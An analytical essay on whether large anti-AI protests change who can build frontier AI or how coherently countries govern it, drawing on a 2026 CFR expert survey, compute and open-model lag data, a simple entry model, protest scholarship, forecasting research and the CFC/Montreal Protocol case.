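# Whether large-scale public protests against AI change who holds frontier capabilities or how AI is governed

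## What counts as protest, frontier capability and coherent governance

Protest, in the broad sense, is public collective action to press a demand. Protests against artificial intelligence (AI) include marches outside company offices, strikes over automation, and residents' campaigns against data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips on which companies train and run AI models. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked foreign policy experts how large protests would affect AI's future up to 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that a narrow majority expected little effect on how many actors can build the most advanced systems, and that opinion was divided over the effect on international rules.

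Protests could change how AI is governed without changing who holds frontier capabilities, or the reverse, so asking only whether they "work" would miss both cases. For example, protesters could win common international safety tests while the same three companies go on building the best models. Or residents could block so many data centers that only the richest companies can still find sites, while governments get no closer to a shared rule.

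### The two outcomes

The results come from CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, in which respondents placed the world of 2035 on two sliders. The first, capability distribution, measured how many actors can build frontier AI, from two or three at the concentrated end to dozens, each with its own development capacity, at the diffused end. The second, governance coherence, measured how far major countries follow common AI rules. It ran from coherent, where all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, to fragmented, where each runs its own competing framework.

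"Frontier" means the most advanced capabilities AI systems have at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a review for the World Internet Conference, also defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training effort. The frontier moves as AI improves, so a country that in 2030 builds a model as good as the best of 2026 will not have joined it. Very capable AI can therefore spread to everyone while only two or three actors remain at the frontier.

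Being able to build a system also differs from having one. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does). CFR's diffused end point requires the means to produce the next model, which a copy does not give its owner.

Coherence is different from strictness. Governance would be coherent if the United States, China and the European Union (EU) all enforced the same reporting rule, even a lenient one. If protesters in one country won a moratorium (a temporary official halt) on training new frontier models, that country's rules would become much stricter, but the world's rules would probably become more fragmented.

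CFR names the four combinations of the two outcomes:

| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| **Diffused capability** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

The world of late 2026 is closest to Contested Hegemony. The label "fragmented" fits fairly clearly, but whether "concentrated" fits depends on how one treats developers a few months behind the leaders.

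### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Three US companies have the leading AI models. In a November ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order changes from month to month and from task to task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index in October, six different models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, each led at least one of its nine component tests.

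Most of the money for this work is private. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefense AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Segal calls the AI world "bipolar", with the United States and China far ahead of the rest, but the United States has much more computing power than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also found that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 percent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

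Open-weight models are the main counterweight, but estimates of how far they trail vary a good deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Using its own index, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

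How far open models appear to trail also depends on the type of test. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The Artificial Analysis index fits that pattern. When it relaunched in October with 60 percent of the index based on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also introduced different tasks, so the private questions and answers may not explain the whole increase.

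The lag is therefore somewhere between three and ten months. If only developers at the frontier count as having frontier capability, the list is three companies, all in one country. Including developers three months behind adds Moonshot and perhaps a few other Chinese companies.

### Why frontier training needs so much computing power

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

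operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model ten times larger on ten times more data takes a hundred times the arithmetic. Companies have kept paying for it because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that performance improves at a predictable rate with larger models, more data and more compute (chips, data centers and electricity). Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

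The same source puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, the training would take about 16,000 years on one H100 and two months on a hundred thousand of them. Real training runs take longer because the chips operate well below full speed.

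The leading data centers in mid-2024 had a capacity of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which estimates the capacity of the largest site of 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.4 million. Sites this large use as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

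Data centers therefore give protesters a point of pressure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can govern compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, partly because large training runs are detectable and physical chips can be withheld. Similar reasoning applies to protest. A company can keep an algorithm secret, but it cannot hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a town. It also needs land, permits and a grid connection before it can switch the data center on, and neighbours and local officials can object at each step.

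Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A cancelled data center might therefore have served ordinary cloud customers, and a frontier company that loses a site can try to outbid other users for capacity elsewhere. But Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less capacity to bid for. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that experts disagree about concentration because some expect scaling laws to hold, which keeps frontier AI expensive, while others expect breakthroughs that make it smaller and cheaper. If the second group is right, blocking large data centers will also matter less for who can build frontier AI.

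### The rules in late 2026

The EU has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act carries penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global turnover, according to CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. China governs AI through central state oversight. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, the first version to mention AI explicitly, became enforceable on January 1, 2026.

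AI governance in the United States is patchier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The federal government has also used its buying power. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal reads the episode as a sign that nobody has settled whether firms or the state should govern AI.

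Some voluntary commitments cross borders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the three current leaders as well as France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the risk levels at which they would hold a model back. No government can enforce the promise itself, so it falls short of what CFR means by coherence. A binding international treaty appears in CFR's 2026 questionnaire only as a hypothetical event.

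Countries are unevenly prepared to govern AI, which affects enforcement. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study measures readiness within each country, not whether countries' rules agree, so it is indirect evidence on coherence. But governments that cannot yet check compliance domestically would struggle to enforce a common rule in other countries.

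### Three grievances

People who protest against AI want different things, and their grievance largely decides whom they put pressure on.

Residents near data centers object to local harms such as higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. They take these complaints to county boards, utilities and state legislatures. When they win, the developer usually stops the project, moves it or accepts conditions. These protests can affect frontier capability only by changing the supply of compute.

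Workers and unions object to AI eliminating work or making it worse, and they press employers and lawmakers to limit how firms use it. When they succeed, they change how AI is deployed. This doesn't directly affect who holds frontier capabilities or whether AI is governed coherently, but it could do so indirectly if lost sales make investors less willing to pay for the next round of training.

Another grievance is catastrophic risk, a term Qiao and colleagues use for widespread harms that are hard to reverse, chiefly from loss of control over highly autonomous systems and from the spread of dangerous capabilities. They say the conditions that could trigger such harms remain poorly understood. Campaigners with this concern tend to demand that companies halt or slow the training of more powerful models. Since a halt in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, many also want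 an international agreement. Of the three grievances, this one bears most directly on both outcomes, and meeting its demands would require the most from governments.

Protests mix these motives, and a resident at a hearing about water may also worry about jobs. But the distinction matters for reading the CFR survey, whose question covered "large-scale protests or political movements" over job displacement, energy costs or environmental concerns and did not mention catastrophic risk. The experts' answers therefore offer little direct guidance on marches for a halt to advanced AI. They also combine labor disputes and data center fights in one estimate, though the two may well have different effects.

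### Counterfactual influence

A law that follows a protest might have passed without it. Counterfactual influence is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them.

Suppose a country has a 30 percent chance of joining a binding AI agreement within three years if nobody protests, and a 36 percent chance if large protests take place. The counterfactual influence of the protests is 6 percentage points. Of every 36 cases in which the country joins after protests, about 30 would have happened anyway, so organisers who claimed credit for the agreement would be right only about one time in six. This assumes that protests never deter a government that would otherwise have signed. If they provoke a backlash, their counterfactual influence can be negative.

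The same protests can affect each outcome differently. They might add 6 percentage points to the chance of an agreement and nothing to the chance that a fourth company reaches the frontier. A small effect can still be important, since adding 6 points to the chance of a treaty that governs the most powerful AI systems could matter more than adding 60 points to the chance of winning a single zoning decision.

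The probability of an outcome without protests is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Comparing places that had protests with places that did not is unreliable when something else causes both the protests and the outcome. For instance, a serious AI accident could lead people to protest and legislators to act in the same week, and the protests would seem to have caused the new law even if they had changed nothing.

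## What the surveyed experts expect protests to do

CFR asked people who follow the subject what difference they would expect protests to make, which is one way to work around the missing comparison. Respondents expected protests to have a greater effect on governance than on the number of actors who can build frontier AI.

### Who answered

CFR ran the survey from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and Brandt and Segal published the results on July 30. CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two. The item on protests was in the second section, so about 356 people could have answered it.

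Only about 230 people answered the optional questions about themselves, and more than a third of respondents did not. Of those who answered, 84 percent were based in North America, 5 percent in Europe, and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey therefore includes very few views from China or the EU, whose governments would have to accept any common rule. Those who answered were also old, with 41 percent aged 65 or over and 1 percent under 35.

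Of the respondents to CFR's survey, 28 percent worked in international relations or security studies, the largest field, 17 percent in AI or computer science research, and 8 percent in civil society or advocacy. On a scale from one to five, 73 percent rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance a four or five, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly. CFR did not ask what they knew about protest. The respondents were generally better placed to judge how governments react to one another than how a march changes a vote or how losing a data center site affects a training run.

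### What CFR asked

CFR asked respondents how much each of seven events would shift their two estimates for 2035 "if it occurred within the next three years". The last event listed was "large-scale protests or political movements opposing AI" over "job displacement, energy costs, or environmental concerns".

That wording doesn't specify the number of protesters, the country or the duration. "Political movements" can include election campaigns, so one respondent might have pictured a month of marches in Washington and another a party that wins seats in several countries on an anti-AI platform. The wording doesn't cover campaigns to halt training, which are based on concern about catastrophic risk.

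There is a subtler problem too. How far an event would shift someone's estimate is not the same as how much the event would cause. Suppose a respondent thinks common rules have a 30 percent chance with large protests and a 10 percent chance without them, so that protests add 20 points. If the respondent is already 90 percent sure that large protests will happen, the overall estimate is 28 percent, and news of the protests raises it by only 2 points. If the respondent thought protests only 20 percent likely, the estimate would start at 14 percent and the same news would raise it by 16. In general:

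shift in the estimate = effect of the protests × (1 − probability already given to them)

So a respondent who already expected large protests could answer "minimal" while believing that they matter a good deal. Probably few respondents reasoned this carefully, and Brandt and Segal treat the answers as expected effects. But the survey may understate how much influence experts think protests have, because protests over jobs and energy costs were easier to foresee in 2026 than, say, the nationalisation of an AI company.

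### The answers

On capability distribution, 54 percent of respondents expected protests to have minimal effect, 25 percent expected them to lead to diffusion and 22 percent to concentration. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Only 5 percent expected strong diffusion and 5 percent strong concentration, so about nine in ten expected a modest change at most.

Opinion leaned more clearly one way on governance. Of the respondents, 44 percent expected protests to make governance more coherent and 35 percent expected minimal effect. Brandt and Segal do not state the share who expected more fragmentation, but subtraction leaves about 21 percent. So roughly two in three of those who expected any change in governance thought protests would bring countries' rules closer together.

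Protests could make AI governance more coherent without making it very coherent. More than 80 percent of respondents put coherence in 2035 below the midpoint of the scale, with an average of 32 out of 100. A respondent who moved from 30 to 40 because of protests would answer "more coherent" but still expect competing frameworks.

The other six events give a sense of scale. The table shows the shares that Brandt and Segal state in their text, with a dash where they state none.

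| Event within three years | Who can build frontier AI | Common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source model matches the frontier | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| Global South countries build shared compute | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| A leading AI lab is nationalised | Over 60% expect concentration | – |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence, 9% minimal effect |
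| Binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| US–China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect fragmentation |
| Large protests | 54% expect minimal effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% minimal effect |

Respondents were almost four times as likely to expect a minimal effect on governance from protests as from an accident. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because CFR specified an accident "with international repercussions" but didn't say whether the protests would cross borders. The wording favors a treaty even more, since adopting one is close to what CFR means by coherent governance. It is therefore odd that the share expecting a treaty to make governance more coherent wasn't closer to 100 percent. Some respondents may have assumed that countries would sign and then not comply.

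CFR also asked about each event separately, although they could easily happen together. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to significant international change if decision-makers have prepared for it, for example by drafting treaty frameworks that governments can adopt quickly. If that is right, an accident alone would change less than the survey implies, and whatever persuades governments to prepare, which might include protests, would be partly responsible for the change. A respondent who thought protests had this effect could record it only under protests, which would then look weak in any scenario without an accident.

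### The margin of error

If CFR had drawn its respondents at random from a large population of experts, the usual margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Of the 356 people who answered, 54 percent expected protests to have minimal effect on capability. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the true share could be from 49 to 59 percent and might not be a majority.

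By the same kind of calculation, the 9-point lead of "more coherent" over "minimal effect" on governance is borderline, because the margin of error on the difference is also about 9 points. Its lead over fragmentation is solid, at about 23 points with a margin of 8. On capability, the 3-point difference between diffusion and concentration is not meaningful.

All this accounts only for random sampling error, but CFR did not draw a random sample. It invited people in its own network and counted whoever replied. Brandt and Segal say that their sample captures expert expectations and does not statistically represent the broader population. It may not represent experts on AI governance either, since members with strong views on AI were probably more likely to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire about it, and no formula corrects for that bias.

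### Two camps on who will build frontier AI

The surveyed experts based their opinions about protests on very different expectations for 2035. On capability distribution, 46 percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60. Answers clustered toward the two ends of the scale, so an average would describe a view that few respondents held.

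Brandt and Segal think the split probably comes from the disagreement over whether frontier AI will stay expensive. They also suggest that respondents may have understood diffusion differently. Someone who counts every country running a strong open-weight model will see diffusion, while someone who counts only the developers of the newest models will see two or three actors. Both explanations could be true.

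Views also differed by age. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, as did 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent of the 95 aged 65 or older. Without the oldest group, 57 percent of respondents would have expected concentration, reversing the headline result. The published results do not explain the gap or break down the protest answers by age. If age changes the forecast this much, it could also change the answers on protests, where the majority was just as thin.

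The split also makes it harder to interpret the 54 percent who expected minimal effect on capability, because respondents who expect small, cheap models have less reason to think that blocking data centers matters. A breakdown of the protest item by camp would help, but Brandt and Segal do not report one.

Brandt and Segal reverse the questionnaire's scales in parts of their write-up. On the original sliders, zero meant fully concentrated or fully coherent, and 100 meant widely distributed or fully fragmented. Their average coherence score of 32 corresponds to 68 on the original slider. Their median of 67 for respondents aged 35 to 49 is a concentration score, which corresponds to 33 on the original.

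### What the survey leaves out

CFR did not ask respondents to explain their ratings of protests. It invited comments on a different question, which of the four possible worlds would be most stable, and asked for confidence levels only on the two slider estimates. A respondent who had thought hard about protest movements therefore counts the same as one who chose the middle option without much thought. The 54 percent of experts who expected minimal effect also do not imply a 54 percent probability of minimal effect, because they might all have been nearly certain or all close to undecided.

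The survey's fieldwork also ended before New York's moratorium in July 2026, that summer's incidents with AI agents, and the November ballots. By mid-September, according to CFR's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had moved the risk of self-improving AI to the center of public debate. That risk is close to the grievance the survey item omitted. The published figures do not show whether experts asked the same question today would give protests more weight, or would attribute any change to the incidents and conclude that the protests merely followed.

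In *The Coming AI Backlash*, CFR fellow McGuire predicts that public anger will lead to substantial changes in AI policy, though the form of those changes is uncertain. McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election, because voters will lose jobs to AI and will not accept a lack of regulation. In a poll McGuire cites, 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones.

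The forecast mostly concerns domestic policy, which could change a great deal without affecting either of CFR's two outcomes, so it conflicts less with the survey than it seems to. McGuire wants the United States to combine regulation at home with the largest possible lead over China. A backlash that produced this combination would be a major success for public pressure but would leave frontier capability as concentrated as before.

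### What scholars of protest expect

Academics who study protest are more optimistic about it than CFR's respondents, although the two groups answered different questions. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* reports a poll of 120 academics, mainly in political science and sociology. Apollo Academic Surveys, which ran the poll, published the full answers in *Social Change and Protests* (2023). Nine in ten of the scholars thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective overall. Asked what makes a movement succeed, they rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption highest of the listed tactics.

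The experts' optimism depended heavily on the issue. For causes with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change, 69 percent thought disruptive tactics could be effective. For causes that are well known but unpopular, such as opposition to vaccines, 30 percent did. On animal advocacy, which Social Change Lab treats as having low awareness and low support, 48 percent called disruption at least somewhat effective and 42 percent called it at least somewhat ineffective. On climate, 45 percent also agreed that disruptive protests backfire, for example by lowering public support or making new policy less likely. Social Change Lab suggests that the experts had different tactics in mind, since blocking a company that causes the harm might help while other kinds of disruption only annoy people.

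AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Regulation is popular. Brandt and Segal report that 74 percent of Americans said in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough. But when McGuire wrote, AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the problems Americans consider most important. By the scholars' reasoning, protests for regulation should have decent prospects if AI becomes a higher priority for voters. Protests for a complete halt might fare worse, because people who want more regulation do not necessarily want a halt.

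The scholars also thought a movement's most useful organisational strength was the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events. This fits badly with CFR's separate ratings for protests and accidents. If the scholars are right, a movement does best just after something has gone wrong, and a respondent who credits the resulting law to the accident has left out the movement's contribution.

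There are reasons to discount this survey as well. Social Change Lab first contacted about 100 academics who edited leading journals or whose papers it had read and thought good, and asked them to pass the questionnaire to two or three colleagues. Just over half of the original group replied, so more than half of the final 120 respondents were probably referred by colleagues. People may also go into this field because they believe that movements matter, much as foreign policy experts may be inclined to look to states. The public is far more sceptical. Social Change Lab cites a YouGov poll in which 78 percent of people in the UK said that disruptive protest hinders its cause.

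The scholars judged whether protests advance the protesters' goals, mostly through national policy. They did not consider how many companies can build a technology or whether rival powers agree on rules for it, though some of their comments bear on these questions. Kevin Gillan of the University of Manchester told Apollo Academic Surveys that technical considerations dominate some policy areas, where expertise and perhaps business support could matter more than public opinion. Frontier AI looks like such an area. Louisa Parks of the University of Trento, who mostly studies international organisations, has found that public opinion and links to the grassroots are key there too, because they make mobilisation possible. Her experience gives some support to the 44 percent who expected protests to help with common rules. Several other scholars, including Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin,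 Madison, who wrote that "context always matters", objected to generalising at all.

### How well such experts forecast

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how well people like CFR's respondents judge probabilities. It analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 57 percent of the time.

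Friedman graded each person with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not), so lower is better. Anyone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

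The officials also leaned toward believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent, possibly because people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Friedman thinks this habit may help explain why foreign policy analysts tend to overestimate the chance that the status quo will change.

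If CFR's respondents share the habit, the 44 percent who expected protests to make governance more coherent is more likely too high than too low, because protests followed by a summit are easier to picture than protests followed by nothing in particular. The majority expected minimal effect on capability despite this tendency, which makes their forecast slightly more credible.

But the officials in Friedman's study were mostly giving quick answers about current facts. They were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future, though that may be because those questions were harder. Analysts with more time can be underconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found this in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit.

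CFR's nine-year horizon raises a further difficulty. In Expert Political Judgment, a project for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political forecasts, experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields. On policy changes, they had trouble beating someone who simply projected past rates forward. Accuracy also fell as events got further away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran up to 25 years ahead (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers say these results undercut the common view that specialists in world politics can hardly beat well-informed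 generalists.

The nuclear result is mildly encouraging for CFR's capability question, which also concerns how many actors will master an expensive and closely guarded technology. However, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas the leader in AI can change within a month. They also warn that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude.

They expect experts to forecast better than others only where feedback on past forecasts teaches them to turn knowledge into accurate judgments. Forecasts about counterfactual influence never get that feedback, so even in 2035 nobody will be able to check whether the 44 percent was right. CFR also asked for one related forecast that can be checked, the probability that a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement, will be in force by then.

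## How protests could change who builds frontier AI and how it is governed

CFR's respondents rated the effect of protests but did not have to explain how it would come about. How it comes about matters because protests can raise or lower the number of frontier developers, depending on which companies they slow. The effect of protests on common rules depends more on how politicians and firms react.

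### Routes to the number of developers

Protests could most directly change who builds frontier AI by delaying developers. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a developer whose compute arrives six months late has about 45% (1/√5) of what it would otherwise have had at that point. If every developer is delayed by six months, their order stays the same and frontier capabilities arrive later. If only the leaders are delayed, they lose much of their three-to-ten-month lead over the best open-weight models. If only a challenger is delayed, the leaders pull further ahead.

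Protests can also raise the fixed cost of building frontier AI. To win over a county, a developer may have to pay for lawyers, environmental studies, local benefits or its own power plant before it trains anything. The richest companies can afford this most easily.

Some developers will move abroad instead. The same company then trains the same model in another country, so the number of actors doesn't change, although the host government gains leverage because it controls the permits and the power supply. The number would rise only if the host bargained for its own development capacity, or if the move delayed the leading developer long enough for another to catch up.

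Protesters may also persuade politicians to cap the size of training runs, which would bind only the largest developers. Or they may try to change company policy directly, by making it harder for companies to keep staff or customers. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) describes a company-wide meeting in September at which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the firm was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, though this did not commit it to doing so. Days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. The timing fits pressure from insiders, but that summer's incidents with AI agents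 could explain the change just as well.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

A standard economic model of entry shows why higher fixed costs favor concentration. Suppose n identical companies sell interchangeable AI services, and the price falls as they sell more:

price = a − b × total quantity sold

Here a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether, and b is how far the price drops with each extra unit. Let c be the cost of supplying one more unit, mainly the chips and electricity needed to answer a request. F is the fixed cost of getting to the frontier, which a company pays however much it sells. If each company picks the quantity that earns it the most, given what its rivals sell, each one earns:

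profit before fixed cost = (a − c)² / (b × (n + 1)²)

Every new rival reduces this amount, because it lowers the price and takes customers. Companies keep entering until the profit only just covers F. Setting the two equal gives:

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If (a − c)² / b is 100, the right-hand side is 10/√F. The market then supports nine firms if the fixed cost F is 1, and four firms if F is 4.

The number of firms must be a whole number, so a small increase in F may not change it. At F = 5 the market supports three firms, the number at the frontier in late 2026. Raising F by 20 percent, to 6, still leaves three, but raising it by 30 percent, to 6.5, leaves two. So a respondent could expect protests to make AI development more expensive and still reasonably answer that protests would have minimal effect on concentration.

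Higher running costs and weaker demand also tend to reduce the number of firms the market can support. If more expensive electricity or a consumer boycott reduced a − c by a fifth, (a − c)² / b would fall from 100 to 64, and with a fixed cost of 4 the market would support three firms instead of four.

The model leaves out that AI companies differ in their costs, chips and staff, and that their products aren't interchangeable. It also assumes that companies pay F once, when they have to pay to reach the frontier again with each generation of AI systems. Investors may cover losses for years in the hope of later profits, and a government may fund a national developer that could never break even. The model also counts sellers, and a company can sell AI services profitably without being at the frontier. The model can indicate the direction of the effect, but it can't predict the number of firms.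 Critics of costly approvals for genetically modified seeds make a similar argument about the seed industry.

### A cap that binds only the leaders

The entry model assumes that all firms are identical, so it cannot represent a rule that restrains only the biggest ones. Such a rule has the opposite effect.

If a follower trains with a tenth of the leaders' compute and both increase their compute fivefold a year, the follower stays ten times behind. If governments cap training runs at the size the leaders have already reached, the follower catches up in about 17 months (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years). Anyone else who can raise the money can also reach the cap. A voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would give followers the same chance to catch up.

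That calculation somewhat overstates the followers' prospects. Capped leaders could stay ahead by finding better algorithms, and followers who have been copying the leaders' methods would have less to copy. The outcome also depends on where the cap applies. If it covered only the United States, Chinese developers could pass the American ones and continue alone, which would change who leads without adding many actors. In CFR's terms, a cap that every major country enforced would lead toward Inclusive Governance, while a cap in one country might lead toward Fragmented Multipolarity or a different kind of Contested Hegemony.

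Protests could therefore either spread frontier capabilities or concentrate them. CFR's respondents who expected any effect split almost evenly between diffusion and concentration, as they might if some pictured higher costs for everyone and others pictured limits on the leaders.

### Routes to common rules

Politicians often can't tell how many voters are seriously worried about an issue. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) analyses what they can learn from the size of a protest. Each person in the model has some private information, such as personal experience of a policy's effects, and decides whether to take on the burden of protesting. A political leader sees how many people turn out, then decides what to do.

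Protesters face a free-rider problem, because someone who stays at home benefits from a better policy as much as someone who marches. Lohmann showed that self-interested people may still have reason to take part, and that their turnout informs the leader. But some extremists will march regardless of what they know, in order to manipulate the decision, and apathetic people will stay at home regardless, so a sensible leader learns little from either group.

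For example, suppose 50,000 committed opponents of AI will march regardless, and another 100,000 people will join them if public concern is broad, but only 10,000 if it is narrow. The leader can then infer broad concern from a crowd of 150,000 and narrow concern from a crowd of 60,000, even though 60,000 people looks impressive. On this theory, a movement gains more influence by bringing out first-time protesters than by getting its regular supporters to march again.

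Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995) added people who act in support of the status quo, so the policymaker learns from turnout and abstention on both sides. In a data center dispute, residents next to the site have much stronger reasons to attend a hearing than the many customers who would each benefit a little. An official who understands this will not take a room full of opponents as proof that most of the county is opposed.

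These models describe a single decision-maker, but coherent governance requires several governments to choose compatible rules. Protesters in the United States inform politicians there about American voters. China's government tightly restricts demonstrations, so it would learn much less this way. Protests could therefore work as the models describe in one country and still leave international governance more fragmented.

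A politician who ignores the signal from protests may lose an election to one who doesn't. But a winner who has promised voters a particular national law may be less able to compromise on it in negotiations with other countries.

Campaigners also go where decisions are easiest to influence, which depends on what political scientists call the political opportunity structure. In the United States that often means a county board or a state legislature. Local victories create different rules in different places, and companies that have to follow all of them may ask for a single national standard. That standard could well be weaker than the strictest local rules, but it would give the national government one position to take into international talks.

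The campaign against CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, partly followed this path. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) recounts how US environmental groups publicised the danger from 1974 and helped bring about the first national bans later that decade. Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organised a consumer boycott, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation, which helped governments to strengthen the treaty in 1990.

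Protest was only one cause of the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, and probably not the main one. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had realised that global rules could create a profitable market for its CFC substitutes. Harrison also cites an estimate that the protocol would have brought the United States roughly $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had joined. AI companies have no substitute for frontier models to sell, and governments do not yet think restraint is worthwhile if they act alone. The CFC case is therefore better evidence that protests can speed up an agreement that suits companies and governments than that protests can produce one against their interests.

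### Whether AI will spread regardless

All these routes assume that people can slow or redirect a technology as useful as AI. The best-known sceptic is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, argues that breakthrough technologies deliver great value, get cheaper and spread, and that "proliferation like this is the default". It classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, leads to further inventions and comes to be used across the economy. Past attempts to keep such technologies out eventually failed. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan closed itself off for almost 300 years.

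Harrison replies that the examples themselves show restraint can last a long time, and that even a short pause in AI development might be vital if the danger is serious enough. The Ottomans held out against printing for more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg. The best open AI models trail the leaders by months, so a two-year delay would be considerable.

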